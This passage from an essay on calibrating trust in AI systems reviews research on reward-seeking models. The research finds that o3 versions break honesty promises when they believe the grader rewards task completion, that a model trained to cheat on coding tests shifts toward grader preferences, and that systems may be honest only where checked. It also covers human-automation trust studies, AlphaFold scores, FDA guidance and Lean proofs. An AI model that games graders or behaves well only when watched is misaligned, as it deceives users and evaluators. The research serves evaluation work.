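A model that pursues reward and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI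 model behaved.

The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor to be honest. If a model ignores the grader, the documents about the grader shouldn't make it break more promises.

They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

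| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had learned to please. They also taught versions of o3 about harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between other parties changed comparatively little.

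Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues took a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests and tested it on different tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These were unreleased versions without safety training, and the tests covered coding. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, "not as a global binary trait". The same model might focus closely on graders when it writes code but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

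Even so, their results complicate the choice between one trait and many. A late version of o3 keeps its promise 91% of the time when it expects the grader to reward honesty, and 13% of the time when it expects the opposite. Both figures may come from a single general tendency to do what it expects the grader to reward. A user who saw only the first figure would think the model honest, and one who compared the two might think it had separate habits. So even if one disposition governs everything a system states, that disposition may not be honesty, and it can produce honest answers in some situations and dishonest ones in others.

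### Whether a lie counts for more than a clean record

If a system's honesty may depend on whether it expects someone to check, good and bad results in tests don't carry equal weight. Suppose a buyer thinks a new system has a 60% chance of being honest everywhere, a 30% chance of being honest only where people check, and a 10% chance of being dishonest everywhere. Testers ask a series of questions whose answers they know. Either of the first two kinds of system has a 95% chance of passing, and fails only if the testers mistake an error for a lie. The third kind has a 5% chance. By Bayes's theorem, the buyer's estimates should change as follows:

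| Kind of system | Before the test | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 60% | 66% | 21% |
| Honest only where people check | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Dishonest everywhere | 10% | 1% | 68% |

A pass raises the estimate for general honesty by 6 points, and a failure lowers it by 39. More tests of the same kind barely help, because the first two kinds of system always do equally well on them. The estimate cannot exceed 60/90, or 67%, however many tests the system passes.

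This asymmetry comes from what the tests can detect, so it would exist even if good and bad traits spread equally easily in training. It disappears if testers can find questions on which the first two kinds of system behave differently. Højmark and colleagues' method is one way to do that, though it requires permission to retrain the model. Disguising the tests could also work, if the system can't detect them.

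A failure should count heavily only if it was a lie. If the testers called honest errors lies half the time, a failure would lower the 60% only to 55%. The original GPT-4o occasionally wrote insecure code but gave no misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, so one bad program would have been a poor reason to distrust everything else it wrote.

A real lie can also have a narrow cause. In the chat models Ying and colleagues studied, flattery looked different internally from other falsehoods. If a system agrees with a user's mistaken belief, we should be more careful about its answers when users state their opinions first, but we have less reason to doubt a date it gives to someone who expressed no view. Deliberately hiding a flaw from a user who asked for help is more worrying, because Betley and colleagues' controls suggest that this is the kind of conduct that spreads to other situations.

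*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in units smaller than character traits. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that certain contexts can activate and that influences what the model does. One such pattern could be "agree with an expert who has stated an answer", which might operate in medicine, law and mathematics. If honesty consists of many patterns like this, grouping situations by subject would make less sense than grouping them by what leads the model to depart from the information it has, much as Elliott groups scientific problems by what makes them hard.

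The museum needs to know whether the system will make up a reading when none is available. Its 400 Akkadian passages hardly test for that, because the system could read nearly all of them. The specialists could instead carve meaningless marks into a stone, photograph it as they did the seal, and ask for a translation. If the system returned a confident sentence, they would have good reason to disregard its sentence about the seal, however well it reads Akkadian. If it answered that it couldn't read the marks, that would be better evidence of honesty about undeciphered writing than another hundred correct translations, unless it had simply recognised the stone as a fake.

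## How people and institutions decide what to trust an AI with

Few users will deliberately test whether an AI system makes things up. Most judge it by the answers they happen to have seen. They may form one impression of the whole system or a separate one for each kind of task. Psychologists were using cockpit instruments to study this choice long before chatbots existed.

### One faulty gauge

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish system-wide from component-specific trust. A pilot who finds that the fuel gauge is faulty will also start to doubt the altimeter if their trust is system-wide, but not if it is component-specific.

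Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid for spotting failures, and the aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system.

With only two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so distrusting the whole system might be reasonable. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but the bad aid still reduced people's use of the good ones. False alarms did more damage than missed failures. Telling people about the aids doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust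 Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), participants given information and feedback about four aids performed better overall but still largely treated the aids as one system.

The effect also appears when people only imagine a fault. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to picture a flight. Those who imagined the oxygen masks dropping by mistake had less trust in the masks, and in other devices such as the autopilot and the landing gear, than those who pictured an uneventful flight. In a second study, with 120 people, a faulty fuel warning light in a rental car had much the same effect.

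This may be reasonable. The same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one is some evidence that the airline maintains its planes poorly. But in the gauge experiments, people could see that the other aids kept working.

More recent evidence is less one-sided. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. Every room's automation worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room's automation worked only 60% of the time. The table gives the students' average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

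| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, the students lost trust only in the living room (the small drop for the other rooms could be chance). With one voice, they lost trust in the living room but gained trust in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed opinions of the rest. But those rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the students who rated them at 65 were closer to the truth than those who rated them at 42. The number of voices made no clear difference to behaviour. Both groups used the living room's automation less than the other rooms' after it became unreliable.

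People don't always lose trust in a whole system when one part performs badly. Lopez and colleagues point out that three multi-day studies were among the few to find component-specific trust, which suggests that people may learn to separate the parts of a system with practice. But those studies involved a handful of parts with visible boundaries, whereas a chatbot answers questions about drugs, contracts and cooking in the same window and the same voice.

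### From one question to the next

An AI system's abilities aren't divided into labelled categories, so its users have to guess which questions resemble one another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles.

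For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. If a model correctly answered a question about a television comedy, for example, they drew no conclusion about its arithmetic. This is much closer to claim-by-claim trust than the gauge experiments suggest. Wrong answers seemed to change people's estimates more often than right ones did. A program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the responses predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

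However, people often misjudged which tasks a model could do. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing where in one puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

Because of such errors, a better model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon notice the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they ask it nothing else and get no wrong answers. They assume the second can do all of mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

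To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. If b is the probability a person assigns to the model answering correctly, the score for one question is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α penalizes misplaced confidence more. GPT-4 scored highest with α at 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and lowest with α at 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

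The reversal is real but tiny. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong. They would have given those answers about a 62% chance of being right if they came from GPT-4, and 61% if they came from Alpaca, a far weaker model. A bigger worry is that people expected most of the wrong answers to be right, whichever model gave them. All eight models are now old, and users have had more practice since.

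People make these errors partly because they judge difficulty by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans would also be hard for a language model, and likewise for easy tasks. Judging by human difficulty works well with a human expert, since anyone who can do calculus can nearly always add.

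### Carrying an impression between tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested directly whether people keep separate estimates of an AI's accuracy on different tasks. They told 240 people that one AI assistant would help them with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, but the researchers had written its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

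Participants who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. They did adjust somewhat for the new task, expecting more of the assistant on travel and pictures than on grammar.

Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carryover as irrational. People who don't know how good an assistant is can learn something about its general quality from any task, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A statistician using the partial pooling described earlier would also carry part of a record into a new domain. Carryover misled people in this experiment only because the researchers had chosen three very different accuracies. Someone who had just seen the assistant fail at grammar had no way of knowing that it would be more accurate on the next task.

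Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly. The researchers asked each person in advance what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and worked out from this how much weight the person gave to their starting opinion. Suppose someone starts at 70% and gives that opinion the weight of nine earlier answers. After a wrong answer, Bayes's theorem requires a drop of

0.7 / (9 + 1) = 0.07

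or 7 points, to 63%. On average, people moved only about half as far as they should have, which in this case would leave them at about 66%. After ten grammar questions with three right answers, the estimate should be 49%, but someone who moves half as far each time will still be near 59%. They will then take part of that inflated estimate into the next task.

People may care less about which tasks an AI fails than about how many it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, and the failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

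Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more. But separate judgements about easy and hard diagrams can cancel out in an average bid. Someone who concluded that the tool was bad at easy diagrams and good at hard ones might bid low for the first and high for the second, and average the same as someone who learned nothing from the pattern.

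### Trust by subject and by person

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate how much they trusted short paragraphs of advice, with and without disclaimers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave paragraphs about medicine an average of 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for information about AI. They saw no evidence of how accurate the advice was in each field, so they were not basing these ratings on anyone's record. The paragraphs also differed in content, so the medical ones may have been more believable. With so few people and such a small difference, the study is at most a hint that users bring different expectations to different subjects.

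Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared two professions by combining the results of a medical experiment with those of an earlier one in which 157 people dealt with an academic adviser. In the medical experiment, 166 people imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician worked alone, asked an AI for help, or had an AI that monitored the scan automatically. In some versions the technician made a mistake and then corrected it.

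In both professions, the human expert's mistakes lowered people's opinion of that expert on all eight measures that the experiments shared. The researchers found no systematic difference between the professions in the size of the drop. Trust in the AI changed comparatively little when the human made a mistake. Like the students with four voices, people can evidently form separate judgments when a human and a machine are visibly different agents. But the AI in these experiments always gave correct help, so we can't tell whether an AI's mistake in medicine would have made people trust it less in advising.

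### Assistants that are always wrong

All of this assumes that people find out when an AI system is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers had instructed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

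In the third and largest of the four experiments, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth conversation, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure about. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others never were. The table shows how often the assistant talked participants out of the correct answer in that fifth conversation.

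| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't | 38% | 48% |

When participants received feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one participants felt unsure about, and the assistant persuaded them about 90% of the time whether it had been right or wrong before.

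The participants had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. Before it had any record, it was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, at least on questions where people held confident views. People who got no feedback also judged the always-wrong assistant to be wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but this suspicion didn't affect what they did.

People learned that the assistant was unreliable, but even with feedback they couldn't tell why. They thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

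Trust also began high and fell when people learned of mistakes. The researchers had expected people to be wary until the assistant proved reliable. Someone who starts with high trust and lowers it only after visible mistakes will trust an AI system most where mistakes are hardest to see. The museum would have this problem whether it kept one level of trust or fifty, because mistakes in the Indus readings would never be discovered.

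### What a single verdict saves

Nobody seems to have tested how many separate levels of trust a person can maintain for one AI system. The experiments used two to eight parts or tasks, and people could maintain separate levels for three or four in some conditions but not even for two in others. They are unlikely to manage anything like the hundreds of combinations of domain and type of claim that a careful tester might distinguish.

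A single verdict spares them much of this work. They have only one verdict to remember, they can improve it with every answer they check, and they can use it as a starting point for a new kind of question. How much accuracy they lose by relying on it depends on how much the system's accuracy varies between tasks. For example, suppose a user would be right 70% of the time on each task without help. With the three accuracies that Biswas and colleagues used, she would be right 60% of the time overall if she always accepted the assistant's answer, 70% if she never did, and 77% if she accepted it only on questions about pictures.

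She can get the full benefit with a general rule and one exception, without three levels of trust. This is probably how sensible people treat a colleague who is reliable about everything except deadlines. Exceptions are hard for an individual user to find, because one person gets too little feedback in any one area. An institution can collect results from thousands of users, find the exceptions, and build them into the product or the rules for using it.

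### A score for each part of a protein

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold helps biologists decide which parts of its predictions to trust. It gives each amino acid in a predicted protein structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely that part of the prediction matches the protein's real structure.

To calculate the real score for one amino acid, they measure its distances to its neighbours within 15 ångströms. They then work out what share of these distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. If an amino acid has 20 neighbours and the prediction gets 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four levels, the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and the score is 82.5.

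AlphaFold's developers describe predictions with a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and those below 50 as very low. Low scores often mark stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. So a biologist can trust the high-scoring core of a predicted structure and ignore a low-scoring end without judging AlphaFold as a whole.

Predictions with high confidence scores are still sometimes wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with data from X-ray crystallography. Errors in the parts predicted with the highest confidence were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. About 10% of these parts had errors that made them useless for detailed work such as drug design. A biologist can't tell from the score whether a particular part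 belongs to that 10%. The score therefore has the same weakness as any other group average, though the groups are much smaller than "everything AlphaFold predicts".

A high pLDDT also supports only claims about the protein's shape close to each amino acid. Two sections of a protein can both have high scores while AlphaFold's prediction of their positions relative to each other is very uncertain. To judge those positions, biologists have to look at a separate measure, the predicted aligned error, which estimates how far out of place one amino acid will be if they line up the prediction with the real structure at another.

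AlphaFold learned to produce these scores by comparing its predictions with structures that scientists had already worked out. Nobody could train a translation system this way to score its readings of Indus seals, because there are no accepted readings to compare them with. If the system learned to score its readings from Akkadian, its scores might not be reliable for the seals.

### A stated context of use

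A regulator has to decide whether a model is good enough before it has a long record in use. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a method in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The company doesn't have to show that its model is credible in general, only that it is credible for a stated context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering a particular question. The method has seven steps:

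1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
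7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone decides who goes home, a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a medicine. The manufacturer also tests a sample of the vials by other means, so it relies less on the model.

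If the evidence is too weak at the seventh step, the company can collect more, add safeguards, change the model, give it a smaller role alongside other evidence, narrow the context of use, or drop the model. The right choice depends on the decision, and the same model could be adequate for one use but not another.

The FDA issued this guidance as a draft for public comment. Guidance of this kind describes the agency's current thinking and doesn't bind companies, even in final form.

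The method assesses a system for a particular context of use, which is much narrower than a domain such as "medicine". It also considers what depends on the answer, which a track record leaves out. A museum needs much less evidence to include the system's reading in a list of ideas to investigate than to print it on a label. But the fourth step still requires establishing credibility, usually by comparing the model's output with known results. There are no known results for readings of the seal, so an honest assessment would have to stop there or reduce the system's role to suggesting ideas.

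### Prescribing from a short list

Utah has limited what an AI system may prescribe and reduces physician supervision as the system treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial that began in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards, and after that a physician reviews a weekly sample.

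The short list reduces the harm from a mistake more than it reduces the number of mistakes. Even if the system badly misjudges a patient, it can't prescribe one of the acne tablets that cause birth defects, so Utah doesn't need to know how well it would choose among them.

The stages resemble the way hospitals give junior doctors more freedom as they gain experience. A short record, however, can establish only a little. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500. The weekly sampling therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in use, especially if the company begins to attract different patients.

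Random sampling also helps against a system that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Such a system could easily pass the first stage, in which physicians must approve every prescription. When they later review only a sample, the system cannot tell which decisions they will see, as long as they choose the sample after it has prescribed.

But reviewers can only find mistakes they can recognise. A physician can tell whether a cream suits the patient's skin and medical history, and can find out later whether it worked. Specialists who reviewed the system's first 100 readings of Indus seals could reject any that were absurd, but they would have no grounds for approving the rest. If they approved whatever looked plausible, the system's record would fill up with successes that didn't show it was reliable. The museum could still limit the system's scope to exclude claims that nobody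 can check. For example, it could allow the system to translate Akkadian and refuse its readings of undeciphered scripts.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can increasingly accept a result without trusting whoever produced it. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof comes from a famous professor, a student or a system that produces a hundred bad proofs for every good one.

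Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system searched through large numbers of possible proofs, most of them useless, but its failure rate was no reason to doubt the proofs that passed Lean's checks.

This is the closest of these practices to Perrin's evidence for atoms, because it concerns the claim itself and needs no track record. Users still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to inspect, and others can write independent checkers.

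They also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which the kernel can't check. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone could prove in Lean that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof would be correct, but a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would believe something false. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began. If an AI system also writes the formal statement, someone has to read it carefully, even if they never look at the proof.

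Few subjects have anything like a kernel, and no program can check from axioms that two drugs interact or that a seal names a merchant. But claims in these subjects can still be checked directly in less strict ways. When Michael Ventris proposed in 1952 that Linear B recorded an early form of Greek, many scholars were sceptical, and as an architect he had no professional record in the field to reassure them. The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's sign values on a newly cleaned tablet from Pylos that Ventris hadn't used. The values gave the Greek word for tripods next to a drawing of a tripod, and words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles" next to drawings of matching vessels.
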